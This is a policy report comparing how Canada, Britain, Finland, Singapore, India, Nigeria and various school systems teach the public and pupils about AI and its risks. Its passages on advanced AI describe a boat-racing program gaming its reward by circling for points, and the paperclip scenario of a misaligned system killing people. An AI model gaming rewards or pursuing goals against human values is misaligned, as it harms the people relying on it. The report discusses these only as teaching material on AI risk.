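The department names three risks that learners should be able to recognise: bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. The strategy adds "unsafe uses". Covering these is enough for the courses to count as AI safety education, but the list is short. The official course descriptions mention neither fraud nor loss of control over AI, although the strategy reports that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity. A 90-minute course can't settle whether AI is such a threat, but it could take five minutes to explain the worry and who is working on it. Education News Canada's *Beyond literacy, students need to be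 fluent with AI* (2026) notes that critics said the strategy as a whole gave too little detail on safety and governance.

Canada also has a draft framework for schools, which Digital Moment's *Building AI Literacy Together* puts forward for comment. The standard for adults is much less clear. In *Q&A*, Cole (2026) asked Cam Linke, Amii's chief executive, what would make an average Canadian "AI literate". Linke had no specific metric and preferred the word "agency", meaning that people can succeed with the technology on their own terms. Agency is a decent aim, but someone has to break it down into things people can do before anyone can write a lesson or a test for it.

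### Choosing who teaches

Choosing Amii let Canada move quickly. Amii had offered AI courses to the public for a decade, and 61 colleges and universities already belonged to its consortium. The strategy appeared in June and the first courses opened in September, which would have been very hard for a ministry starting from nothing. The drawback is that a government in a hurry buys what the provider already teaches. Canada has no standard of its own for adults, so it has left much of the syllabus to Amii, which develops its training with educators and industry partners.

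A programme still needs people to teach in person, and many of them need training first. Most of the college and university leaders Amii (2026) interviewed agreed that students need AI literacy, but they described opportunities concentrated in technical subjects and in well-funded city institutions. The head of AI strategy at one Ontario university thought institutions were "not quite ready" to train students in AI. An online course can run without in-person teachers, but learners who get confused then have nobody to ask.

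Many governments turn to technology companies instead, which often supply courses or software free. In June 2025 Britain announced that firms including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM would give workers free training materials, with a target of 7.5 million people by 2030, which the government has since raised to 10 million. Estonia agreed with OpenAI in February 2025 to give pupils in their 10th and 11th years of school an educational version of ChatGPT. That December, El Salvador and Elon Musk's xAI announced a plan to bring the company's chatbot, Grok, into more than 5,000 public schools. Malaysia's free subscriptions for young people who finish approved courses also tie teaching to a commercial product.

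Canada chose a research institute, but companies are active there too. Thomas (2025), in *Amii Builds on Workforce Readiness Initiative*, reports that Google Canada set up a $13 million fund to teach AI skills to two million Canadians. The fund matches the federal initiative's budget, but came a year earlier and is meant to reach about twice as many people. *AI literacy as a Canadian policy imperative*, an opinion article in The Hill Times, advises members of parliament to expand retraining, using Microsoft's skills programme as a model.

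A company that sells AI has good reasons to teach it selectively. Its course will naturally use its own product, so learners become familiar with that product and some become customers. The treatment of risk is a bigger concern. A company can comfortably warn people about vague prompts or typing passwords into a chatbot, because the remedy is for the user to be more careful. It has much less reason to teach them that its product may be badly designed, that a competitor's is safer, that they could complain to a regulator, or that they'd do better without AI for some purposes. Even if everything in the course is true, learners can finish it believing that the risks of AI are mostly their own fault.

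This argument rests more on reasoning about incentives than on measurement, though it has some precedent. In 2023 UNESCO complained that much of the evidence on educational technology came from the companies selling it. State courses can have the same weakness, as the American text-message course showed with its conflicting advice on personal information. Excluding companies doesn't remove a government's own wish for people to use more AI.

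Defenders of these arrangements reply that most states can't do the job alone. Few ministries employ people who understand current AI systems well enough to write a course and revise it every few months, whereas the companies do. Even Canada, a rich country with three national AI institutes, found only $13 million. In a foreword to the Global Index, Robert Opp of the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) attributes poorer countries' weak record of carrying out AI policies more to shortages of money, infrastructure, technical staff and bargaining power than to a lack of ambition. Without a free company course, a ministry in that position may have no course to offer.

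The reply is convincing about staff and money, but it justifies only accepting the materials, not letting the supplier choose the syllabus or write the test. A government can publish its competencies first, invite several companies to supply lessons on use, and give the lessons on risk to a university, a consumer group or its own safety institute. The contract can bar the supplier from using learners' data for marketing and let the state keep and edit the materials if the company leaves. This doesn't require a large staff, but it does require some bargaining power. El Salvador's plan has one supplier and one product for a whole school system, which would make the company hard to replace. Canada will face a similar problem because it has promised in its strategy to give every post-secondary student access to "trusted AI agents", and whoever supplies them will be well placed to shape students'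 habits.

### Reaching people who would not enrol

A voluntary online course mostly attracts people who are already interested and comfortable online. Canada's plan aims to reach others through public libraries and community groups, especially in rural, remote and northern areas. Jobseekers can find short AI courses through the government's Job Bank website.

In November 2026 Das and colleagues published an attempt to predict whom the strategy would miss, using **simulated respondents**. They drew 3,200 records from the OECD survey, turned each into a written profile covering subjects such as schooling, work, health and use of digital devices, and told a language model, GPT-5-mini, to answer as that person. Each simulated respondent rated 20 policies from the strategy on a six-point scale for how far it supported the policy, how much the policy would improve adults' AI literacy, and how likely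 the respondent was to benefit directly.

The model's ratings for support were in the upper half of the scale 99.5 per cent of the time, compared with 56.4 per cent for personal benefit and 35.9 per cent for improving literacy. The literacy figure is low partly because the model had to rate policies on health data and business finance by whether they would teach anybody about AI.

Simulated people with less experience of technology were much less likely to expect a large benefit. Those who used digital devices a lot at home gave high benefit ratings 63.4 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for those who used them less and 12.3 per cent for those who had never used one. The exception was free introductory training, from which the less experienced group expected to benefit 94.8 per cent of the time, compared with 82.9 per cent for the experienced group.

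These percentages do not measure Canadian public opinion, as Das and colleagues acknowledge. The profiles given to the model included how much each person used technology, so its answers may simply reflect built-in assumptions about such people. Only 48 profiles described people who had never used a device. The near-unanimous support is also hard to believe, because real Canadians are split almost evenly on whether AI is good (34 per cent) or harmful (36 per cent) for society.

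The study is more useful as a checklist. In 1,533 conversations, the researchers had pairs of simulated respondents discuss a policy they had rated very differently. The second speaker opened by agreeing 91.6 per cent of the time, so there was little debate, but the conversations produced practical suggestions: lend people devices, hold short sessions in libraries, staff a telephone helpline, print a guide for people to keep, pay for time off work and provide childcare. One pair noted that somebody who received a training allowance might lose their social assistance. An official could take this list to a community centre and ask real people which items would get them to attend.

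Outreach to people with few digital skills will miss another group, the confident graduates in the OECD data. They already use AI, won't think an "essentials" course is for them, and may be the least inclined to check its answers. Das and colleagues suggest adding material for them on how to check what AI produces. Employers are probably the best way to reach them, because a graduate who would never attend a course at a library might still do an hour's training at work.

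### Fixing the measure of success in advance

Canada's target for teachers shows that progress is hard to judge when a government doesn't define what it is counting. In June the government promised in its strategy to train more than 3,000 educators and put AI learning kits in their classrooms. By September the department expected to "reach" more than 50,000. The two targets aren't directly comparable, because reaching a teacher is different from training one. Amii reported in September that more than 6,600 teachers had been trained through professional development and more than 2,370 had access to its kits. Canada had therefore already doubled its June target if it counted teachers trained, but was about four-fifths of the way there if it counted teachers with access to kits.

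The student target has the same problem. The institutions in Amii's consortium together had more than 900,000 students before the national course opened. If students count as reached when their university joins, the government was 90 per cent of the way to its target of a million on the first day, but it may still be far from the target if they have to finish the course.

A better measure would be a target for how many people complete the course and what they can do afterwards. Learners would take a short test before the course, another at the end and a third some months later, when the novelty has worn off. The government would need a comparison group, because people also learn about AI from the news and from using it. In Canada, community organisations are supposed to run the public course before it opens to everyone, so the government could create a comparison group cheaply by drawing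 lots to decide which organisations start first and testing people at the others while they wait. It has to arrange this before the launch, because it can't collect pre-course results once people have taken the course.

### Nigeria, and help for poorer countries

Nigeria has made almost the opposite choice from Canada, teaching people to build AI rather than judge it. Its communications ministry launched the 3 Million Technical Talent programme in October 2023 to train people for technical jobs, starting with a group of 30,000. Adams and colleagues say the programme gives young people structured training in AI and machine learning, partly online and partly in person. This training takes far longer than Canada's 90-minute public course.

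This makes sense for a country with a very young population that needs jobs, and some trainees could later teach others or test AI systems for the government. It does less for everyone else, since three million people is only a little over one per cent of Nigerians. Technical training also counts as safety education only if it covers what can go wrong. Nigeria's 2025 AI strategy calls for wider literacy and teacher training, but much of the protection that Adams and colleagues praise comes from the law. The Data Protection Act requires a parent's or guardian's consent before anyone processes a child's personal data, and restricts decisions made about people solely by automated means. Neither the law nor the training does much to help a pensioner who gets a call from a cloned voice.

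Poorer governments can get outside help with several of the steps. UNESCO offers a readiness assessment that covers a country's laws, education, economy and infrastructure and can replace the early research. UNESCO's competency frameworks are also free to use. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology, started an AI Skills Coalition in 2025 that offers free online courses. Its partners include Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, so governments that turn to the UN to avoid depending on companies may still find companies involved. UNDP's AI work in more than 50 countries includes strategy, trust and safety, and training.

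Other governments also help. Canada's International Development Research Centre and Britain's Foreign Office jointly fund AI4Development, a programme that also helped pay for the Global Index. China announced a capacity-building plan in 2024 that includes workshops for developing countries. This kind of help is best suited to getting started, because a visiting expert can help draft a framework in a week, but the work of paying local teachers and updating lessons in several languages continues for years.

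Donors also have their own preferences. Vilas Dhar runs the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American funder of AI projects. In another foreword to the Global Index, he admits that the field too often pushes for curricula and literacy campaigns because they are "measurable, fundable, and less contested". A poor country may therefore find it easier to get money for an AI course than for a regulator who could act on what the course's graduates report.

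## How is the general public taught?

Governments cannot make adults go back to school, so programmes for the general public have to compete for people's free time. Anyone can enrol in a free open online course, work through lessons and exercises at home over several weeks, and earn a certificate. A short module for workers takes minutes or hours and ends with a badge they can show an employer. In a subsidised class, a college or company teaches and the state pays some or all of the fee. An awareness campaign brings a simple message to people who have not sought training, often through workshops or libraries. An official warning covers one danger, such as scams that use a cloned voice, and what to do about it.

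The courses mostly teach people how AI works or how to use it. Adults are more likely to get practical advice about fraud from the campaigns and warnings, which are much shorter.

### Finland's long course

Elements of AI, the free Finnish course that opened in spring 2018, is still running. It has had more than two million sign-ups and has graduates from over 170 countries, according to its website. About 40 per cent of participants are women, more than double the average for computer science courses. The introductory part requires no programming or complicated maths.

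*Open Online Course Elements of AI*, Aschemann's guide on an EU skills website, estimates that the course takes 30 to 60 hours, or five to ten hours for each of its six chapters. The chapters cover what AI is, how it solves problems, real applications, machine learning, neural networks and the impact of AI. Each chapter has three units, and each unit ends with a short online test. To earn a certificate, a learner must complete at least 90 per cent of the exercises and get at least half of them right.

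Finland exported the course, aiming to teach one per cent of EU citizens, or roughly 4.5 million people. According to the University of Helsinki's *Elements of AI online course now available in 22 EU countries*, 244,902 people across the EU had enrolled by spring 2021, and 15.9 per cent of them finished. That is about 39,000 people, less than a hundredth of the target. The EU total evidently excludes Finland, because about 2 per cent of Finns, or around 110,000 people, had finished the course.

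The comparison is a little unfair to the rest of Europe, because Finns had been able to take the course for three years, while Spain and Slovenia had only just launched it. FCAI's *Elements of AI has introduced one million people to the basics* records that worldwide sign-ups passed one million in 2023, and they have since reached two million. But even if all two million people were EU citizens who had finished the course, Finland would still be less than halfway to its European target.

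Free online courses often have low completion rates because students can drop out without penalty. By contrast, Xu and colleagues report that 206 students finished their AI literacy course at the University of Texas and only seven withdrew. Those students were earning credits towards a degree and had a live class every week, which few governments could offer to millions of adults.

Elements of AI covers AI's harms to society in its last chapter, so someone who drops out after three chapters has probably missed the material on risk.

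The course also shows that a translation has ongoing costs. *Elements of AI course continues to increase artificial intelligence skills among Europeans*, from Finland's Ministry of Social Affairs and Health, explains that the European Commission translated the course into all the EU's official languages and that local partners helped to launch it. The original plan was to keep it free for Europeans in 2020 and 2021 only, but it has stayed free. Nobody is actively maintaining the Austrian version, however, and Aschemann says the provider is looking for a new national partner and sends Austrians to the German version in the meantime.

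### Britain's short courses and badges

Britain's science and technology department runs the country's programme, which started in June 2025 and expanded on 28 January 2026. The OECD's *UK AI Skills Hub* (2026) listed it as active in July 2026. Any adult can use the AI Skills Hub, a website that links to courses from many providers. The most prominent are 14 free "foundation" courses, some taking less than 20 minutes.

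Skills England checks each foundation course against a list of six skills. People who then complete a course receive a virtual badge for their CV or social media profile. Smith, who chairs the agency, says the badge confirms that people "have learned all the AI foundation skills". That is a lot to claim for a 20-minute course, which would spend just over three minutes on each skill if it divided its time evenly.

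The foundation courses are free, but *AI Skills Hub risks 'copy and paste of past failure'* (Patel, 2026) reports that about 60 per cent of the more than 590 courses on the hub charged a fee when it relaunched. *UK government is embroiled in controversy over flagship AI training hub* (Lovelace) reports that the consultancy PwC runs the site after winning a £4.2 million tender.

It's hard to tell how many people the programme has taught. The UK government's *Free AI training for all* announced that it had delivered one million courses between June 2025 and January 2026, but a person who took five courses is counted five times. Patel reports that the figure covers every course taken with 11 industry partners, including those taken by employees, and that the department refused to break it down because of "commercial sensitivity". Google, one of the partners, has been training people in Britain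 since 2015, according to the announcement, so some of these courses would probably have happened without a government programme.

Britain has had trouble counting users of online training before. In 2020 the education department spent more than £1 million on a website that pointed people to free digital and numeracy courses. The newspaper FE Week later revealed that the published figures counted web hits as "registrations" and that some "completions" were people who had looked at a resource for three minutes. The department paused publication of the data after the statistics regulator raised concerns.

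The new hub has also had quality problems. Lovelace found that it linked to a copyright module that taught "fair use", an American legal doctrine that doesn't apply in Britain. A learner who relied on this lesson could break the law. The company that made the module said the hub had used it without permission.

Since then the government has put more money into adoption. In June 2026 it launched a £200 million fund to help businesses learn and adopt AI, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government pumps £200m into AI skills and adoption* (2026). In December it announced free training and discounts on digital and AI tools for small businesses, in partnership with 17 technology and finance firms. The title of the announcement, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Up to 95% discounts offered through partnership to help small businesses* (2026), suggests that the priority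 is adoption.

### Classes in Singapore and a mass course in India

Singapore relies more on subsidised classes, which it funds through a system it built before ChatGPT existed. Since 2016, citizens aged 25 and over have had a S$500 credit to spend on approved courses in any subject, and in 2024 the government gave those aged 40 and over another S$4,000. The government can add AI courses to this system, which adults already know.

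Singapore's new Skills and Workforce Development Agency launched more than 200 AI courses on 16 September 2026. Tan (2026), in *Singapore launches over 200 AI courses, new skills centre*, reports that eligible citizens aged 18 and over who attend any of the selected courses also get six months' free use of certain premium AI tools, twice as long as the subscription in Malaysia's scheme. The free access should attract people to the courses, and practice with a real tool helps them learn. But the state is also giving more AI to every eligible learner, including those who would be wiser to use it less after the course.

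A catalogue of 200 courses can suit both an accountant and a shopkeeper, but what people hear about risk will depend on which course they choose. Singapore teaches judgment separately, through its national reading initiative, so someone who takes only a class on AI tools could easily miss that teaching.

India is trying to reach far more people with a single course. In November 2025 the IndiaAI Mission, a programme of the electronics ministry, launched YUVA AI for All, a free online course with six modules that takes about four and a half hours. Learners who finish get a government certificate. The course uses Indian examples and covers what AI is, how it is changing work and education, and how to use it safely and responsibly.

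India's target is 10 million people, the same as Britain's. That is nearly a third of Britain's workforce but only about 0.7 per cent of India's population, a smaller share than the one per cent Finland first aimed for. India's cyber security workshops, the main official response to deepfakes, have reached fewer than one Indian in a thousand. A very large country probably can't teach most of its adults through courses, at least not soon, and has to rely on messages that people can absorb without enrolling.

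### Campaigns and warnings

A good warning describes a trick and gives people a way to defeat it. In March 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, warned that scammers could clone a person's voice from a short clip posted online, then call a relative, pretend to be that person in an emergency and ask for money. It advised people not to trust the voice and to call the relative on a number they knew. In December 2024 the FBI suggested that families agree on a secret word to prove who was calling.

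The FBI also told people to look for distorted hands in fake images, but that kind of tip soon goes out of date. A family's secret word still works against a perfect voice clone, as long as the family remembers it and keeps it secret. A government can't update every lesson every month, so it should favour advice on checking who is calling over advice on spotting fakes.

An agency can publish a warning cheaply and within days of hearing about a new scam. But people have to see the warning, remember it and act on it when they believe, for example, that their daughter is in trouble. Workshops let people practise. India's are too large for everyone to rehearse a scam call with the instructor, but participants could rehearse with the person next to them.

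The big courses largely lack advice about cloned voices. The Elements of AI unit *The societal implications of AI* mentions a tool that imitates voices, but says its output "still has a notable robotic tone". That was true of the software in 2018, but anyone who learns it today may conclude that a voice that doesn't sound robotic must be real, which would make them easier to scam.

### How much of a course is about risk

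The table compares the two European syllabuses with the American text-message course.

| Programme | What most of it teaches | Where risk comes in | Risks of advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements of AI | How AI works | One unit of 18 on harms to society, plus one on predicting the future | Yes, but the 2018 version dismissed them |
| British foundation courses | Using AI tools at work | One skill of six, plus checking for errors as part of another | None in the required skills |
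| American text-message course | Writing prompts and finding uses for AI | Warnings about wrong answers, fake videos and sharing personal data | None |

Elements of AI spends little time on risk, but it teaches that part well. In the unit on society, learners read how a program that sorts job applications can discriminate against women because it learned from the past decisions of people who did. Removing gender or ethnicity from the data may not help, since the program can infer them from names and addresses. On privacy, they read how researchers identified many of the users in a set of anonymous Netflix ratings by matching the ratings with those on a public film website. The unit also teaches some scepticism about statistics. It points out that a famous estimate, which put 47 per cent of American jobs at risk from automation, rested on subjective judgments about which tasks machines could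 do.

This unit also covers regulation, which the British benchmark leaves out. It explains that the EU's data protection law lets learners ask a company what data it holds about them, have some of that data deleted and get an explanation of how the company processed it. According to the text, nobody is sure what counts as an explanation when a neural network has millions of parameters. The unit doesn't cover the EU's AI Act, which came into force in 2024. It also treats faked evidence mainly as a threat to public trust, with examples such as a politician's speech on television, so learners get no advice about fraudsters who ring them at home.

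In Britain the content depends on Skills England's *AI foundation skills for work benchmark* (2026). Four of its six skills are writing clear instructions, using AI for routine tasks, using simple automation software and adjusting a tool to get better results. The other two, grouped as "responsible and ethical", are understanding the risks and consequences of using AI, and analysing information with AI tools, which includes checking outputs and spotting errors. Adjusting a tool can also include changing its privacy and safety settings, so more than one of the six skills concerns safety. But the only risk the agency explains is that AI can be inaccurate.

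Workers do need to know about that danger, but they also need to know what to do when an employer uses AI to judge them. In *The Real Cost of the UK's 'Free AI Training for All'*, Carmi, Duarte and colleagues (2026) complain that the programme seems to leave out people's rights, how to negotiate over AI at work and whether to use it at all. They also object that all 14 foundation courses come from big American organisations and train people on those organisations' platforms. These critics aren't neutral, since they want the government to support local literacy groups instead, but they are right that the benchmark doesn't mention rights.

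Britain already has a better list. FutureDotNow, a coalition that promotes digital skills at work, has revised its framework to include deepfakes, AI-powered scams and rules for handling data. Skills England could add these to the benchmark without lengthening a course much, since a lesson on ringing back a suspicious caller, for example, takes a couple of minutes.

### Do people learn about advanced AI?

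Elements of AI is the only one of these national courses that clearly addresses the risk of losing control of advanced AI, and in 2018 it told learners not to worry. A Korean blogger, coronasdk, copied that part of the course into a June 2018 post, *About predicting the future*. The course's official contents page, *Implications*, still lists a unit with the same title, though its wording may have changed.

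The 2018 version explains the danger with a well-known thought experiment. Someone asks a very intelligent system to make as many paper clips as possible. It runs short of materials, works out that people are using resources it could turn into paper clips, and kills them. The text calls this the value alignment problem and says it is very hard to specify goals that match human values. It then gives reasons to think such a catastrophe "extremely unlikely":

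- Superintelligence won't emerge from AI methods designed for narrow, practical tasks.
- A system that improved itself would face harder and harder problems, which would slow it down, and it wouldn't have the resources of a whole society behind it.
- A system clever enough to defeat humanity would also be clever enough to realise that nobody wanted the whole Earth turned into paper clips.

The first reason was easier to accept in 2018, when most AI systems did one job. Companies have since built general-purpose models, and several say they want to build systems that surpass people at most work. The second reason is a serious argument, and researchers still disagree about how fast an AI could improve itself.

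The third doesn't work, because understanding what people want isn't the same as wanting to do it. The boat-racing program that went round in circles was rewarded for the points it scored by hitting targets. A cleverer version might have understood that its designers wanted it to win the race, but it would still have been rewarded in the same way.

The unit ended by advising learners to "forget about the Terminator" and focus on more important problems. Its writers had a point that films distract people from bias and privacy, but a learner could have come away believing that experts had settled the matter, which they still haven't.

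It is harder to say whether every public course should cover loss of control. A 20-minute course does better to teach people about scam calls, which they can act on today. A 30-hour course has time for both and should cover loss of control, because its learners are also voters whose governments are deciding how to regulate these systems. It could set out the worry and the main replies in half an hour and let people make up their own minds.

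### Who is left out

Older people are the most obviously underrepresented group. Aschemann reports that a quarter of Elements of AI participants are over 45, compared with about half of the EU's population. A quarter is a respectable share for an online course about technology, but low for one that aims to teach the whole public.

Governments rarely design programmes for people who have stopped working. The OECD's *Ensuring AI technologies work for people* counted 154 measures to boost AI skills in 25 EU countries. It sorted them by audience, into school pupils and their teachers, university students, workers, foreign talent, women and "other groups, including older people". Only ten measures, from seven countries, fell into that last group. Retired people have no category of their own, although criminals who clone a grandchild's voice target people their age. Britain lets pensioners take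 its courses, but these teach people to draft work messages and automate reminders.

Other people find any website hard to use. Content Design London's *The public deserves services that are useful, usable and safe* concluded that the AI Skills Hub fails basic accessibility standards and is confusing to navigate. Content Design London is paid to improve services like this, but Sue Pember of HOLEX, a network of adult education providers, also told Patel that the platform was hard to navigate, and questioned whether it would support people with low skills or little digital confidence. The American course avoids some of these problems by sending its lessons as text messages, which people can receive without a computer.

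Community groups can help people whom a website can't. *AI skills at work* (Slater, 2026) describes the Good Things Foundation, a British charity that uses plain English, very short lessons and community support to reach people whom AI might otherwise leave behind. Someone who is afraid of pressing the wrong button can ask a person sitting beside them. In-person help costs more per learner than a website, but it is probably the only method that will work for many people.

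The British government is trying something similar in Barnsley, a former mining town in northern England. In August 2026 it announced two schemes to help residents use AI to apply for jobs and prepare for interviews (Cabinet Office, *Barnsley residents to get practical AI training to help them find work*, 2026). In November it gave four more projects just over £800,000 in total to train care workers, women returning to employment and builders (Cabinet Office, *Care workers, women returning to employment and builders*, 2026). These people are unlikely to look for an AI course on their own. Both announcements concentrate on practical uses of AI, but a trainer already teaching care workers would need very little extra time to cover cloned voices and keeping patients' details out of chatbots.

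Some people are excluded by language too. Elements of AI was available in 26 languages by 2023, far more than most courses, and 24 of those were official EU languages. Offering courses only in official languages doesn't help Europeans who are most comfortable in Catalan, Romani or Arabic. Many of them can follow a course in the national language, but older migrants often can't. Translating a 60-hour course into dozens of small languages, as UNESCO's Recommendation would imply, and keeping every version up to date would be very expensive. A government could translate a one-page warning about voice cloning into all of them for far less, and local radio stations could read it out to people who never go online.

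## What do schools teach about the risks of AI?

Schools teach nearly every child for about ten years without having to persuade them to enrol, so eight lessons on AI a year would add up to more teaching than most adults will ever get from a public course. But timetables are already full, so a ministry has to fit AI in among the existing subjects, and where it puts AI affects how much pupils hear about the risks.

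### How AI gets into a curriculum

Some countries teach AI as a separate subject. India's Central Board of Secondary Education introduced it as an optional subject in 2019. A separate subject has its own textbook and exam, and may have a teacher who has studied it. But an optional subject mostly attracts pupils who already like computers, and pupils who don't take it are just as likely to encounter deepfakes.

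More often, schools teach AI within an existing subject, usually computing. Computing teachers already know some of the material, but they may concentrate on the technical side. *Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026), the draft plan for an OECD test of 15-year-olds, warns that AI literacy can become disconnected from its social and ethical context if it is taught narrowly. Citizenship and media teachers are used to discussing propaganda and rights, but they may struggle to explain why a chatbot invents a source.

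A government can also set a minimum number of hours for AI education and let schools decide where to fit them in the curriculum. This is easy to enforce, because an inspector can count lessons. But unless the rule also covers content, a school could spend all the hours teaching students to write prompts, without covering the risks of AI.

The European Commission and the OECD prefer to spread AI across all subjects. *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (Rowe, 2026) explains that people consulted on the two organisations' framework wanted material that teachers could use in existing lessons, not another subject. For example, a history class can check an AI-written account of a war against the sources, which is also good history teaching. The danger of this approach is that every teacher assumes a colleague is covering the risks.

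### The two international models

UNESCO's 2024 framework for students sets out 12 competencies, one for each of four topics (a human-centred mindset, the ethics of AI, AI techniques and applications, and AI system design) at each of three levels (understand, apply and create). Half of them are about ethics or human responsibility. In ethics, pupils start with the main controversies and principles, go on to "safe and responsible use", and finally learn to build ethical safeguards into a system's design. Under the human-centred mindset, they learn that people should stay in control of AI and answer for what it does, and what citizens owe one another in a society that uses it.

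The framework for teachers works the same way, with five topics and three levels. Its ethics topic begins with principles and safe use and ends with teachers helping to write rules for AI. Because both frameworks treat ethics as a separate topic, a ministry that adopts either one can check whether a textbook covers it.

*Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026), a non-binding framework from the European Commission and the OECD, sets out 19 competences in four groups: engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and shaping it. Each competence has three levels, with a classroom example for each level, making 57 in all. All four groups cover ethics, which doesn't have a group of its own. The Commission and the OECD published the final version on 18 June 2026, after more than 2,000 people had commented on a draft.

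Six of the 19 competences deal mainly with something that can go wrong:

| What pupils learn to do | One of the classroom examples |
|---|---|
| Decide whether to accept, revise or reject what an AI system produces | Check AI-generated restaurant tips for their home town against other sources |
| Examine how recommendations can narrow people's views | Discuss how social media recommendations might affect the way people vote |
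| Compare the energy and resources that AI systems use | Explain how training a large model compares with a household's energy use |
| Explain how AI can amplify bias | Explore why facial recognition works better for some groups than for others |
| Analyse whether a use of AI fits ethical principles | Weigh discounts from a shopping tool against the browsing data it collects |
| Analyse how AI can protect or violate authenticity and intellectual property | Discuss AI-generated music that imitates a famous artist |

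Pupils also learn to decide whether to use AI at all. In one exercise, the teacher calls out everyday tasks, and pupils go to one of four corners of the room to show whether they would leave the task to AI, do it with AI's help, keep it for people or can't decide. They defend their choice and can move if someone convinces them. Rowe writes that pupils should recognise refusing or limiting AI as a responsible choice. Government courses for adults, which often aim to increase AI use, rarely teach this.

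The framework also covers chatbots that act as friends well. Its introduction, which appears in German in the OECD and European Union's *Lernende für das KI-Zeitalter befähigen* (2026), cites a survey in which 72 per cent of American teenagers had used an AI companion. Some had chosen one over a person for a serious conversation. In the lesson on this topic, pupils look at screenshots of chatbots and discuss how "streak" counts, character names and overly agreeable replies might keep people using them. The framework's levels don't correspond to ages, so a teacher could use this advanced lesson with 13-year-olds, but a school that works through the levels in order will reach it late.

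### What the lessons miss

None of the 19 competences or the 57 examples deals with fraud or cloned voices. Deepfakes come up in the section on skills, but only as something pupils should avoid making, so it doesn't cover pupils who appear in one. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, counted 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, according to Adams and colleagues. Children need to know which adult to tell about a fake sexual image of themselves, how to get it taken down, and that they won't be in trouble for reporting it. A teacher could cover this in one lesson without showing anything unsuitable.

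The examples also leave out the AI systems that schools use. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit of ten European school systems, Bolger and Dennehy (2025) note that the EU's AI Act treats four uses in education as high-risk: deciding admissions, evaluating learning, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and monitoring for cheating in tests. These systems evaluate pupils, but none of the 57 examples covers what a pupil should do if software wrongly flags them for cheating.

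The competences don't cover loss of control over advanced AI either. In the nearest example, pupils watch videos of self-driving cars and discuss when a person should override the software. The list of background knowledge includes systems that learn by trial and error to earn rewards, so a teacher could easily introduce the boat-racing program that collected points instead of finishing the race, then ask what would happen if a much more capable system had the wrong goal. Sixteen-year-olds can follow that argument, and many have already come across a poorer version of it online.

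Some of the background knowledge may become outdated. Pupils are supposed to learn that AI has no emotions, critical thinking or originality and only simulates them. This is a useful warning for a child who thinks a chatbot loves them, but a poor guide to what AI can do. A system can write a convincing scam without feelings, and a pupil who learns that it cannot really think may expect it to fail at tasks it does well. It would be safer to teach pupils how to find out what current systems can do than to teach them a list of things AI lacks.

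### What four countries require

Kazakhstan is drawing on both international models, but the four countries below differ a great deal in how much they require.

| Country | Compulsory? | Starting age | Teaching about harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Yes in Beijing: at least eight hours a year since September 2025 | 6 in Beijing | Ethical and safety challenges, in the national computing curriculum |
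| Kazakhstan | Planned for all schools by August 2028, with 8–10 lessons a year | All grades | Risks, ethics and responsible use |
| Estonia | No, schools join a national programme | About 16 | Mainly the danger of letting AI do the thinking |
| United States | No national requirement, as states control curricula | Varies | Varies, and the federal order sets no syllabus |

Beijing's city government requires schools to teach at least eight hours of AI a year, a rule often mistakenly described as national. Hangzhou requires ten. Schools in Beijing can teach AI separately or include it in subjects such as information technology and science. A pupil who stays for all 12 years should get at least 96 hours, which is less than one lesson a month during the school year.

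China's national computing curriculum, published in 2022, includes a lower-secondary module on AI and the "smart society" that covers ethical and safety challenges. In 2025 the education ministry issued rules on generative AI in schools, which bar primary pupils from using open-ended content generators on their own and give older pupils more freedom. It makes sense to combine lessons with limits on use, since a seven-year-old can't be expected to manage a risk just because a teacher has explained it.

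Kazakhstan first set rules for AI in education and is now adding lessons. In September 2025, two ministers approved a framework for 2025–2029 by joint order. The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Establishes National Standards for Artificial Intelligence in Education* describes standards for ethical use, data protection and academic integrity in schools, colleges and vocational institutions. El.kz's *Kazakhstan integrates AI into school education* (2025) adds that the changes cover curricula, teacher qualifications, digital textbooks and assessment.

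Kazakhstan's education ministry is running a programme with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to teach pupils about AI. According to the Government of Kazakhstan's *“Day of AI Qazaqstan” Initiative Launched in Secondary Education* (2026), every pupil should understand how AI works, what it can do, its risks and the responsibilities of using it. The first stage covers basic concepts, examples and ethics. In the second, experts from Kazakhstan and the United States are writing a curriculum for all grades, with 8–10 lessons for each school year. Schools will teach the lessons in computing classes and can fit a year's set into one term.

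The same programme introduces AI tools into mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and other core subjects, so pupils could spend far more time using AI than learning about it. In May 2026 a presidential decree gave the government until 1 July to approve a plan for the "broad integration" of AI into secondary education. The plan includes personalised learning, digital infrastructure, teacher training and the protection of pupils' data, according to the Government of Kazakhstan. If pupils use AI in chemistry every week, a few computing lessons in one term won't be enough, and the chemistry teacher will also need to point out the AI's mistakes.

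Estonia's AI Leap programme began in September 2025 with about 20,000 pupils in their 10th and 11th years of school, who were to receive the educational version of ChatGPT. It is a partnership between the state and companies, not a compulsory subject. The organisers worry most that pupils already use chatbots to avoid thinking, so they want teachers to show them how to learn with AI instead. That is a real risk, and the OECD and the European Commission also warn that pupils who use AI may hand in better work without any lasting gain in learning. But a programme about studying well with AI can easily leave out how other people might use AI to harm pupils, and this one starts too late for 12-year-olds who already have phones.

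The US federal government can encourage schools but can't set their curriculum. President Trump's executive order of 23 April 2025 created a White House task force on AI education and a national AI competition for students. It also told the education department to favour AI in some of its grants for teacher training. The order's aims are AI literacy, early exposure to the technology and a skilled workforce, and it contains very little about harm.

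What American pupils learn about the risks of AI depends on their state and often on their school district. A 2024 California law defines AI literacy to include the technology's limitations and ethical implications. Under the law, the state's curriculum commission is to consider adding AI literacy when it next revises its guidance for mathematics, science and history, but that guidance doesn't require every teacher to give a lesson on AI.

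### Most teachers haven't learned this themselves

All of these plans rely on teachers, few of whom studied AI. The OECD and European Union cite the OECD's 2024 survey of teachers, in which one in three used AI and three in four said they lacked the knowledge and skills to teach with it. Almost 40 per cent had received some training on the subject. In half of the school systems, trained teachers were less likely to report a strong need for more training. This is encouraging, but it reflects how teachers feel about using AI in class, and those who can make worksheets with a chatbot may still not know how to teach students about deepfakes.

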